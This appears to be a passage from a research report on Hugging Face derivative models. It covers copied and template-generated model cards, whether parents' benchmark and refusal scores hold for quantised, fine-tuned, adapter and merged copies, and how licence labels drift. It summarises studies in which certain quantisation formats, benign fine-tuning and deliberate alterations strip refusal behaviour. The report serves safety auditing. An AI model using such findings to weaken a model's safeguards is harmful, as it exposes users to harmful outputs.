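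Generated cards can be even emptier. For example, the card for the retrained BERT model from January 2026, whose software left out the parent, still contained a hidden comment with instructions for the maker to proofread and complete the text, then delete the comment. The card also had a placeholder for the account name and an empty list of results.

*Model Card for alokabhishek/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf-GGUF* includes text written for the derivative. It describes the model as a quantised version of Meta's, names the conversion software and explains the format. Even this card started from a template and still contains the template's instruction to provide a quick summary. The text links to the parent, but the metadata has no base_model entry.

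Many cards combine copied and generated text. One conversion tool on Hugging Face generates a short card that refers readers to the original for details. The uploader mfn has a similar template in which only the model's name changes. A card's text often names the parent, whether a person or a tool wrote it. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, found that reading a derivative's card identified its parent nearly as well as the best reported method that learns from the links between models.

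### Shorter cards

Laufer and colleagues compared the cards of parents and their derivatives when both had one. On average, the derivative's card was about 5,000 characters shorter and the parent's was roughly twice as long, which implies averages of about 10,000 characters for parents and 5,000 for derivatives. All 1.25 million cards in their data averaged about 3,600 characters, with a median of about 2,100, so the parents in this comparison had unusually long cards.

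One reason is that an average over pairs counts a parent once for every derivative. Suppose a famous model has a card of 12,000 characters and 98 derivatives with cards of 5,000. Two obscure models each have a card of 2,000 characters and one derivative with a card of the same length. Over the 100 pairs, the average parent's card has 11,800 characters and the average derivative's has 4,940. This looks like a steep decline, although the length didn't change in two of the three families.

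Popularity makes the effect stronger, because models with hundreds of derivatives are usually popular, and Wu and colleagues found that popular models tend to have longer cards. The halving fairly describes a typical link in the model tree, but a typical parent's card may differ much less from its derivatives' cards. Averaging within each family and then across families would show how much less.

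A shorter card can be as good as a longer one. A link to the parent and an accurate account of what changed may take 100 words, while a copy of the parent's card with a few additions is longer than the original. If some derivatives in the sample kept their parent's whole card, the others' cards must have averaged less than half the length of their parents' cards.

### Generated text

The 30% figure comes from a search for "automatically generated" and "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, and attributed them to the software people use to make those models. Merging and conversion tools also write cards, but with different wording, so the search missed them. It also missed any card whose maker had deleted the comment as instructed. The true share of derivatives with some generated text is probably well above 30%.

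A more recent survey, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026), found a higher share in a narrower group, the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models in October 2026. It covered the cards of the top 100 and of 200 others drawn at random. In the random group, 51% of the cards used the template that Trainer, Hugging Face's standard training program, fills in after a run, compared with 16% in the top 100.

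These generated cards can contain more information about the derivative than a long copied card. Trainer records the settings of the run, such as the learning rate and random seed, and the resulting model's score. In the random group, 73% of cards gave evaluation numbers, against 49% in the top 100, and Choi and colleagues report that the numbers came from the released model. So for many ordinary fine-tunes, the software publishes a new test result without the maker writing anything. These results are weak evidence, though, because only three cards in the random group gave results from more than one training run, and a score is hard to use without an explanation of the test data.

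Much of the text on the hub is unfilled template. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) counted the words in 1,576,152 README files from December 2025, leaving out function words such as "the". The four most frequent were "information", "needed", "model" and "optional". Hugging Face's template has "[More Information Needed]" in its blank entries and marks several of them as optional, which almost certainly explains the ranking. However, one blank card repeats the phrase many times, so the ranking doesn't show how many cards are blank.

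Bajcsy and Keyrouz also compared card headings with a draft documentation standard from a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency. A card passed if at least one heading roughly matched the draft's template for models. Among the cards of 39 very popular models, 54% passed, compared with 35% of 92 cards from a wider range of models. The researchers didn't compare parents with derivatives, so a shared heading could come from copying, from a template or from two people choosing it independently. They also discarded 14 README files, totaling 56.5 gigabytes, that contained model weights instead of documentation. The longest card in Laufer and colleagues' data, at 18 million characters, may be a similar accident, and a few such files can distort an average.

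Language models can now write whole cards. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, gave a language model the files and papers of 48 models and compared the cards it wrote with the existing ones. Just over half of the generated cards were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. The paper describing each model was by far the most useful input.

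Toma and colleagues excluded derivatives from this test because they wanted original text, and a derivative's card often extends its parent's. This removed 55 of 231 long English cards for popular models. Their example of an extended card was TheBloke's *Llama 2 7B Chat*, for a version of the model in the older GGML format. They didn't count how many of the 55 contained copied text.

The exclusion leaves a gap because most derivatives have no paper of their own. If such a tool were given the parent's paper instead, it would presumably describe the parent and its results in new wording. The content would still be copied, but a search for matching sentences wouldn't find it.

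### Why siblings resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues' finding that sibling fine-tunes are more alike than a fine-tune and its parent was based mainly on metadata, but they saw the same general pattern in the text of cards. Their preferred measure, TF-IDF, represents each text as a list of numbers, one for each common word or pair of words. The number is how often the term appears in the text, divided by the share of all texts that contain it, so rare terms count for more. The similarity of two lists *v* and *w* is:

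(*v* · *w*) ÷ (length of *v* × length of *w*)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists' numbers term by term and adds up the results. Each list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if two texts use the terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms.

Here is a made-up example with four terms, for a parent and two fine-tunes:

| Term | Share of cards containing it | Parent | Fine-tune A | Fine-tune B |
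|---|---|---|---|---|
| model | all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| multilingual | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| automatically generated | 1 in 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The parent's list is (1, 2, 10, 0), A's is (1, 2, 0, 4) and B's is (1, 4, 0, 4). Fine-tunes A and B have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, but only 0.11 and 0.15, respectively, to their parent. Neither maker copied from the other, but both used the same training software and dropped the same word.

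Shared templates could therefore also explain why siblings resemble each other, as could makers changing models in the same direction or generations missing from the tree. The pattern is also weak evidence about copying. Suppose that a share *c* of derivatives copy the parent's card exactly, and the rest use a single template that shares no terms with it. The average similarity between parent and derivative is then *c*. Two siblings match if both copied or neither did, so their average similarity is *c*² + (1 − *c*)².

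If 30% of makers copy, a card's average similarity is 0.30 to its parent's card and 0.58 to its siblings' cards. If 70% copy, the averages are 0.70 and 0.58. Siblings are more similar than parents only when fewer than half of makers copy. Real cards are much messier, but the observed pattern would be surprising if most makers of fine-tunes copied the parent's entire card. The analysis left out quantised models, so the pattern is not evidence about them.

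### How to count copied results

A direct count would start with pairs of models linked by base_model entries. The researcher could sample parents first and then take a limited number of derivatives from each, so that a few famous parents don't dominate. Fine-tunes, adapters, quantised models and merges need separate samples because their makers' tools and habits differ. Each derivative's card should be compared with the version of the parent's card that was online when the derivative's maker published theirs. That version can be found in the parent repository's Git history.

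To find shared text, a program can next split both cards into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and look for runs that appear in both. Suppose the parent's card has 1,000 runs, the derivative's has 1,600, and they share 950. The derivative's card then keeps 95% of the parent's text, and 59% of its own text is copied. A single similarity score would hide this difference. The program should ignore runs that also appear in many unrelated cards, or it will count template text as copied from the parent.

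Test results need separate treatment, because a maker can rewrite all of a card's text but keep the parent's results table. The researcher would extract each benchmark's name, settings and score from the text, tables and metadata, and look for the same combinations in the parent's card. One matching score is weak evidence of copying, because a quantised model could get the same rounded score as its parent when tested. Several scores that match to the last decimal place are much stronger evidence. It also matters whether the maker attributed the scores to the parent, as TheBloke did, or presented them as the derivative's own.

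The last step is to look for new tests, both on the card and elsewhere. For example, Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs*, on the company's documentation site, reports the company's own tests of its quantised Qwen3.8-27B models. Someone who read only the cards could miss tests like these. Even if a thorough search finds no tests, the maker may have run some without publishing them.

The rate would then be:

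cards with copied results and no sign of a new test ÷ derivatives whose parent's card had results to copy

If 600 of 1,000 sampled derivatives had parents with published results, and 210 of them met both conditions, the rate would be 35%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 21%, making the practice look rarer only because many parents had no results to copy. The researcher should also report the rate by uploader. One publisher of quantised models can use the same template on thousands of pages, so a change to it could shift the overall rate considerably.

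### When copying is reasonable

Some facts about a parent model, such as its training data, belong in the derivative's record whatever the maker has changed, because they shaped the derivative too. Xu and colleagues found six instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) whose cards listed datasets, but five listed only data from the later stages of training. For four of those five, following the base_model links up one to three steps led to the original training data. The fifth, a Granite model, was listed as its own parent. Copying the relevant passage into the derivative's card would have spared readers the search, and would preserve the information if the parent's owner deleted the original.

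For a quantised model, it also makes sense to copy the intended uses and known limitations, since the maker isn't trying to change the model's behaviour. For a fine-tune, the same text can be wrong. Someone who has trained a model to stop refusing requests, for example, shouldn't keep the parent's description of its safety training unchanged. A merge has at least two parents, so a card copied from one of them is incomplete at best.

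Test results are the riskiest part to copy, because they may not hold for the new weights. A maker can still include them usefully by naming the model that was tested and giving the date, preferably under a separate heading, so that readers can decide how much weight to give them. Much of the harm comes from leaving out that label, because a reader who sees Meta's scores under a quantised model's name will probably assume that someone tested the quantised model.

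### When the parent's card changes

A copied card does not change when the parent's developer corrects the original. Edits are common enough for this to matter. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found updates to documentation files in about 26% of the models it covered. Some of those updates were no doubt trivial, but others may have been important. For instance, if the developers of pythia-2.8b-deduped corrected their card's apparent error about the training dataset, existing copies would still name the wrong one.

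Even developers who control both copies of a document often fail to keep them in sync. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, studied 325 families of language models with code on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub took an average of about 16 days to appear on Hugging Face, judging by the timing of related edits. In one case, the developer of an Indonesian BERT model updated the model card and corrected model names on GitHub in July and August 2020. The developer resumed work on Hugging Face in late September but mainly carried over configuration and weight files, and some of the information there remained out of date. Someone else who copies the card has less reason to watch for corrections, and two people have to notice a correction before it reaches a copy of a copy.

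A link avoids this problem but can lead readers to information about the wrong model. Xu and colleagues found that the cards for Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeQwen1.5 link to GitHub repositories that their owner later renamed and that now describe Qwen3 models. Linked documents can also differ from the card. For Code Llama, another Meta model, the card gives emissions of 65.3 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent for training nine models, while the updated paper gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve. Both figures may be right, but if a derivative's maker copied one without the number of models, readers couldn't tell which models it covered.

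The safest arrangement is probably a short copy of the essential facts, with links to both the exact version of the parent's card that the maker used and the current version. Readers could then see what had changed.

Researchers could use the same Git history to measure how long errors remain in copied cards. They could take a factual correction to a parent's card, search the cards of older derivatives for the original wording, and check how many of their makers adopted the new wording and how soon. The search should include derivatives of derivatives, since the error may have been copied several times.

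## Do the parent's test results hold for the derivative?

A parent's test results hold fairly well for a mildly quantised copy but are an unreliable guide to fine-tunes and merges, especially on safety tests. Anyone who reads a copied score as the derivative's own is assuming that the derivative scores about the same because it differs only a little from the parent. This assumption fails when a small change to the weights causes a large change in one kind of behaviour, which may not show up in tests of other behaviour.

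Even when the score holds, individual answers can change. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared eight chat models with fewer than two billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using identical questions. One test was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. No model's score changed significantly at 4 bits, but between 3% and 8% of each model's answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse. The parent's results were still a good guide to the quantized model's average score, but they were less reliable for anyone who had checked the parent on a few questions that mattered to them.

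### Quantised models

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights in up to eight quantised formats and compared each copy with the most precise version available. The table gives the largest change in how often any model refused harmful requests, with a language model judging the refusals. The last column counts copies whose general quality held up while a separate measure of refusal fell by at least 10 percentage points.

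| Format | Bits per weight, roughly | Copies tested | Largest change in refusals (points) | Quality held, refusals fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 | 2 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

The parent's refusal rate was a good estimate for every GGUF copy at five bits and above. It was nearly as good for the four-bit copies, although one of the six failed Kadadekar's overall safety review.

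The AWQ and GPTQ copies are the worrying ones because most of them would have passed an ordinary quality check. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B refused 68 points less often than the original, yet its BERTScore, which measures how close a model's answers are in meaning to reference answers, was 8.5 points higher. Kadadekar also found no general link between quality and safety scores across the formats that held for all the models. Each of the 36 pairs of measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

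Abbas and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 1B, in a different four-bit format, NF4, and its refusal rate fell by only 0.4 points. Both studies used AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions. So readers can't tell from "4-bit" on a model page what happened to the model. The rounding method may explain the difference between the two results, but so may the software or the prompt format used in each test, and the two studies can't separate these.

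Quantizing to 4-bit NF4 significantly reduced refusals in four of the eight models, by 18.5 points in the worst case, and significantly increased them in none. At 8 bits, only one model changed significantly, and it refused more often. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, two models changed significantly at 4 bits, with one improving and one getting worse.

Other audits disagree in the same way. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reviews several and finds that even the direction of the effect differs between models and methods. It also notes that none of them compared quantisation with another disturbance of the same size, so random changes to the weights might damage safety just as much. This matters much more for designing a better format than for deciding whether to trust a copied score.

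For a GGUF copy at five bits or more, a short refusal test and a few questions from the intended use are probably enough. An AWQ or GPTQ copy, or any copy below four bits, needs its own full safety test. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, so a copy of a much larger model might behave differently.

### Fine-tunes and adapters

People fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the parent's scores to hold on the task they trained it for. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour they meant to leave alone. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safety training, so using clean data doesn't guarantee that the parent's refusals will survive.

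Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues and three later studies for the claim that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade safety. Toxicity filters on training data don't help, because these examples contain nothing toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes one case in which a chat version of Llama 2 became less safe after fine-tuning on grade school maths problems.

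The damage depends on the data, however. According to the same review of earlier work, examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical notation tend to do the most harm. In the paper's own experiments, safety results became less consistent after fine-tuning, so a single re-test could miss a real decline or exaggerate a small one.

Separate before-and-after figures for adapters seem to be scarce. Adapters are small, but they can stop even large chat models from refusing requests, and some people deliberately alter models to do this. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) audits public derivatives from Hugging Face, some made with adapters, in two families whose root models have between one and two billion weights. Its sample shows what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers picked well-documented models by hand and included some intentionally unsafe ones.

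An adapter's test results apply only to that adapter combined with the parent file it was tested on. If a maker tests an adapter on the full-precision parent and a user loads it on a four-bit copy, the maker's results don't cover the combination the user is running. Makers of fine-tunes and adapters should repeat the safety tests, even if the training data is harmless, and any tests of general ability that users are likely to rely on.

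### Merges

Averaging the weights of two models doesn't average their scores. If one parent scores 70 on a test and the other 80, the merged model can score between them, above both or below both, because a model's output is not a simple sum of its weights.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested an unusually simple case, merging an instruction-tuned model with its own base model. The researchers tried mixtures from 10% to 90% for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The instruction-tuned parent's results on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, did not hold for the merge. As the base model's share grew, scores fell to around the base model's level, about 43% to 60%. The parent's results on WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, did hold, as scores barely moved and stayed between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

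The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because it is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. This is plausible for the two models tested, but the general claim needs evidence from more than two model families. The argument also doesn't address whether the merge keeps the safety scores on the instruction-tuned parent's card, which a user who has read the card will expect. A merge that has slid back towards the base model will score lower. For a merge of two unrelated fine-tunes, there is no obvious lower limit on safety.

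Merging can also restore some of the safety a model lost in fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) does this without extra safety data by combining the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, although, according to the paper, the merged model may inherit the earlier model's biases. A fine-tuned model's poor test result therefore can't be assumed to hold for a merge made from it, just as the parent's good result can't be assumed to hold for the fine-tuned model.

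*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends attacking a merged model directly to find weaknesses that arise only from the combination. It also recommends checking whether safety holds at different levels of ability, because a merge may be safe on simple tasks but less safe on hard ones. Of the four kinds of derivative, merges give the least reason to rely on a parent's scores.

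### How many test requests are enough?

Suppose a parent refuses 98% of harmful test requests and a maker wants to know whether a derivative's rate has fallen to 90%. On 50 requests, the parent would be expected to answer one and a derivative at 90% would be expected to answer five. If both models refused at the same rate, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about one time in five, so the test would be weak evidence of a decline.

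A standard formula gives the number of requests for each model, if both get separate random samples:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ (0.98 − 0.90)² ≈ 134

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The middle bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance. The formula gives a slightly low figure when so few requests get an answer, and a common correction raises it to about 160.

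Using the same requests for both models reduces the number needed. About 100 are enough if every change is from refusing to answering, but more are needed if some changes go the other way, as they often do. When Abbas and colleagues quantised Gemma-3-1B to 4 bits, 17.7% of the 520 requests changed outcome, but the refusal rate fell by only 6.2 points. This means the quantised model answered about 62 requests that the original had refused, and refused about 30 that the original had answered.

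Smaller declines are much harder to detect. A fall from 98% to 96% would double the number of harmful requests that the model answers, but detecting it would take more than 1,100 requests per model. If a maker runs only 100 and reports "no significant change", the test has ruled out a large decline, but the model may still answer twice as many harmful requests as its parent.

### When the test changes and the model doesn't

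These calculations assume that both models were tested and scored in the same way. A maker who compares a new score with the one on the parent's card often can't be sure of that. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference came from the testing software.

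This problem especially affects quantised models, because their makers often report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. One program divides the total error by the number of tokens and another by the number of words. For Llama-2-7B, the first gives 5.47 and the second 8.79. A maker who took the parent's 5.47 from a paper and measured 8.79 on a perfect copy would conclude that the copy was badly damaged.

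Using one method for both models is safer but not foolproof. Abbas and colleagues write the refusal rate that a test reports as:

reported rate = *s* × true rate + (1 − *c*) × (1 − true rate)

Here *s* is the share of refusals that the test detects, and *c* is the share of other answers that it correctly doesn't count as refusals. If both are the same for two models, errors can shrink the difference between the models' reported refusal rates but can't create one. Suppose instead that a parent and its derivative both refuse 98% of requests and *c* is 1 for both, but the derivative words its refusals differently. If the test detects 80% of the parent's refusals and only 72% of the derivative's, the reported rates are 78% and 71%, which looks like a serious decline.

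Something like this happened in their own data. A keyword search found that refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits. After correction against two people's labels, the rise in harmful answers was 2.6 points. Even that figure is uncertain, since the two often disagreed before settling on final labels.

Multiple-choice tests were worse. On a test of telling correct answers from invented ones, the 4-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B appeared to be 9.8 points better than the original when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, but 13.6 points worse when they compared those of the answer letters. With one 8-bit method, changing which questions the program processed together altered roughly as many answers as quantisation had. A careful maker would therefore re-run the parent alongside the derivative, with the same software and settings, and publish both scores.

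### Structured results on the hub

Hugging Face now lets users publish such scores outside the card's text. *Evaluation Results* describes small YAML files in the model repository's .eval_results folder. Each file must give the benchmark, the task and the score. The date, a source link and notes on the settings are optional. The hub shows the score on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard.

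Anyone can propose a score for any model through a pull request, and the hub marks it as coming from the community. A "verified" badge means the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

The format has a field for the benchmark's exact version but not the model's. As with a base_model entry, a reader can only guess the model version from the dates in the repository's history. If the developer later replaces the weights, the old score stays on the page. The verified badge may be based on a fuller record, but the documentation describes its token only as proof that the evaluation can be audited.

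A newer version of the documentation states that leaderboards show only base models by default, so few people may see a hobbyist's test results for a fine-tune. Model owners can also remove a disputed score by closing the pull request, which protects them from false results but lets them remove embarrassing ones too.

Every Eval Ever, the project that Batzner and colleagues describe, stores a fuller record, with fields for who ran the test, their relationship to the developer, the software, the settings, the meaning of the score and each individual answer. The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* reports that the collection holds around 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models. A converter can send scores to the hub with a link back to the full record. So far it handles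 only four benchmarks, all tests of knowledge or reasoning, so it would not have sent the hub any scores that revealed the lost refusals described above.

The core record identifies a model by its developer and name. Contributors could add a commit under additional details, but many leave out far more basic information. Averaged across the 31 formats in the collection, only 23% of records give the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

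Batzner and colleagues also tried to reproduce published results for three models on fourteen benchmarks. Some of Pythia's official answers were empty and had been scored zero, but the same model run locally gave real answers and scored above zero. Anyone who had compared a Pythia derivative with the official zero would have credited the derivative's maker with an improvement that came from a serving fault.

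AISI and EvalEval are now working on the problem together (Ghosh, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*, 2026). A reproducible test is valuable for derivatives because anyone can run it with the same settings on both the parent and the derivative. Each score still needs a commit or, better, a fingerprint of the weight files to establish which model produced it.

A complete record would need the serving settings as well as a fingerprint of the weights, because those settings can also change test results. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) changes only the precision of the model's working memory, not its weights. Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% of 320 harmful requests at normal precision, 65.0% at 4 bits and 34.7% at 2 bits.

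### Who would pay for re-evaluation?

Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The collection covers some 22,000 models with an average of ten results each, so the cost is about $9 to $45 per model. At the same rate, testing every repository on Hugging Face would cost roughly $30 million to $140 million. This crude estimate leaves out the expensive tests, such as those in which a model works as an agent or a person grades the answers. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), some of the most demanding evaluations use hundreds of millions of tokens.

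A basic refusal check is tiny by comparison. If answers are limited to 64 tokens, as Abbas and colleagues did, 160 requests produce at most about 10,000 tokens. AISI's free tool, optstop, could shorten the check further by ending it once the estimate is precise enough. A collapse as large as the one in the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B should be obvious within a few dozen requests.

Testing could also prioritise the most downloaded models. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, annotators examined 2,875 popular models that together accounted for about half of all downloads over five years. Producing ten test results for each of these models would cost between $26,000 and $130,000 at the same rate, which a hub or a public institute could afford. Large publishers of quantised models could add a refusal check to the scripts that already generate their model files and cards.

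Millions of other derivatives have few users. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good that everyone needs but no organisation has enough reason to build alone. Their collection supports this, since five companies made 23 of its 24 most frequently evaluated systems. For an obscure fine-tune, the company that puts it into a product is the most likely to pay for testing, whether or not the law requires a test. That company knows what the model is for and can test that use, but it will do so only if it realises that the scores on the model card are the parent's.

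## What happens to licence terms from parent to derivative?

Most derivatives keep their parent's licence label, but about 15% have a different one, often with fewer restrictions. Few model repositories contain the licence text and copyright notice that should accompany the label. The legal consequences are uncertain because it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights.

### What a derivative has to carry forward

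A licence is a copyright holder's permission to use, change or share a work on certain conditions. On Hugging Face, the uploader names the licence in the card's metadata. Like the base_model field, this is only a declaration. According to Laufer and colleagues, permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, make up over 60% of those named on the hub. They let anyone use, alter and sell a work, as long as copies include the licence text and copyright notices.

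AI companies have often written stricter licences for their own models. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement and a "Notice" file with Meta's copyright line, and to display "Built with Llama" on a related page. Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs a separate licence.

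The derivative's name must also start with "Llama". The Llama 2 licence (Meta, 2023) had no naming rule but barred people from using the model or its output to improve other language models. For Llama 3, Meta required names to start with "Llama 3". The redline *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that, for Llama 3.1, Meta shortened the required prefix to "Llama" and extended the rule to models trained on Llama's output. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that such training is allowed from version 3.1 onwards, with attribution. A model with no Llama weights may therefore need a name starting with "Llama", which hints to users at a teacher model that the hub's model tree can't show.

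Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the naming rule. Meta's August 2026 edit to the Llama 3 licence changed only web addresses, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, apply to Gemma models before Gemma 4. They cover modified copies, other works based on Gemma, and models trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly. Anyone who shares one of these must provide a copy of the terms, mark the modified files and, except for hosted services, include a Notice file. They must also make Google's use restrictions an enforceable part of any agreement of their own. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* lists these restrictions, which include bans on infringing other people's rights and promoting illegal activities. Google can update this policy, so a copy in a derivative's repository may go out of date.

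| Parent | What must accompany a derivative | Limits on use | Required name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Agreement, Notice file | Yes | None |
| Llama 3 | Agreement, Notice file, credit to Meta | Yes | Starts with "Llama 3" |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Agreement, Notice file, "Built with Llama" | Yes | Starts with "Llama" |
| Gemma before Gemma 4 | Terms, Notice file, marks on modified files | Yes, and the maker must pass them on | None |
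| Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 text and notices | None | None |

Google and Meta have both since released open models on simpler terms. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that model under Apache 2.0, and Meta released a new model under the same licence in August, according to Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026). The older models keep their older terms, so a user who sees that a derivative comes from "Gemma" also needs to know which generation. The derivative's name may not show this. Google's *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*, which are nearly the opposite of Meta's rule, ask makers to choose a name of their own and, if they include "gemma" at all, to put it after that name in the repository path.

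### How labels change down the tree

Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of parents and derivatives across 320,065 links. The label changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. The comparison covered more links than the number of fine-tuning links in their data, so it must include other kinds of derivative.

The researchers compared each pair of the 20 most common licences to see which more often replaced the other. They then searched for the ranking that best fitted these results, with licences placed above those that tended to replace them. The best ranking agreed with 132 of 140 pairs and with 84.26% of all changes. The Gemma licence came first, followed by seven others that also restrict use, including four Llama licences. Most of the licences below them don't restrict use. Derivatives of Gemma models that changed label most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT. The data predate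 Gemma 4, so those Apache labels can't have come from Google.

Licences generally change towards more permissive terms, but not all of the 84% of changes that followed the ranking removed a restriction. Apache 2.0 ranks above one of the non-commercial Creative Commons licences, so a switch from Apache 2.0 to that licence follows the ranking but adds a restriction. A switch from MIT to Apache 2.0 also counts towards the 84%, although both licences are permissive.

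Some licence changes are probably mistakes. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the metadata of Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 that is labelled with the Llama 3 licence. A user who trusted that label would think Meta forbids training other language models on the model's output, although the Llama 3.1 licence allows it.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure to be open influences makers more than fear of legal action does. That may be true of some, but others may never have read the parent's licence or may have left a template's default in place. The licence labels alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

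A merged model may have no correct licence label. Suppose one parent has a Creative Commons share-alike licence that allows commercial use and requires derivatives to use the same licence. If the other parent's licence forbids commercial use, no single licence for the merged weights can satisfy both.

### A Gemma fine-tune with an Apache label

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes Gemma 3 12B on medical questions and publishes it with this metadata:

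```yaml
---
license: apache-2.0
base_model: google/gemma-3-12b-it
base_model_relation: finetune
---
```

A hobbyist then quantises the fine-tune, names the start-up's model as the parent and copies the Apache label. A clinic finds the quantised copy while searching for medical models with an Apache licence.

Google lets the start-up add its own terms to the derivative, as long as they don't conflict with Google's. Apache 2.0 contains no use restrictions, so the start-up can't meet its obligations with that licence alone. It could offer its own changes under Apache 2.0 and include Google's terms, restrictions and notices for the rest. The label would look the same whether or not the start-up included them, so the clinic has to open the repository and look for those files.

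If the base_model entries are true, the clinic can follow two links and learn that the weights come from Gemma 3. It can also learn that Google applies its terms to Gemma regardless of where a person got it. The Apache label doesn't establish that Google agreed to drop the use restrictions, or that the start-up had the right to drop them. But the start-up didn't necessarily break its agreement, since the two companies may have made a separate deal.

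The clinic could ask on the model's page, but it might wait a long time for an answer. Wang and colleagues sampled 171 licence discussions on language model pages, and half were still open.

If the start-up had left out base_model, the clinic would have found what looked like an unrestricted root model. The same omission could hide other limits. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from people living in the European Union and companies based there, although they may use products that contain the models. A German company that downloaded an Apache-labelled fine-tune of one of these models, with no base_model listed, would see no sign of the restriction.

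Adapters are a partial exception, because an adapter file contains only the maker's new weights. An Apache label may be accurate for that file, but anyone who runs it also needs the parent model and permission to use it. Google's definition of a derivative, which includes "works based on Gemma", seems broad enough to cover the adapter itself.

### Audits from datasets to applications

Four large audits have followed licences along a different route, from datasets to models to the applications that use them. Three are by overlapping teams: Jewitt, Li and colleagues' *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues' *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026) and Jewitt, Li and colleagues' *Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026). The fourth is the study by Wang and colleagues. Their headline figures sound alike but measure different things:

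| Audit | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Hugging Face to GitHub* | 362,424 links from a model to an application | Conflicts between the two licences | 35.5% |
| *Permissive-Washing* | 4,077 models with permissive labels | Models without the full licence text | 95.8% |
| *Permissive-Washing* | 2,104 links from a model with complete paperwork to an application | Applications that kept the model's copyright notice | 5.75% |
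| *Hidden Licensing Risks* | 68,778 chains | Chains with a conflict between neighbouring licences | 52% |
| *Don't Trust the Label* | 232,270 chains | Chains that include something with no declared licence | 62.3% |

For the February audit, Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains and selected the 28,724 in which the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. These contained the 4,077 models in the table. Only 132 of the models (3.2%) had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 well-known organisations, seven had both.

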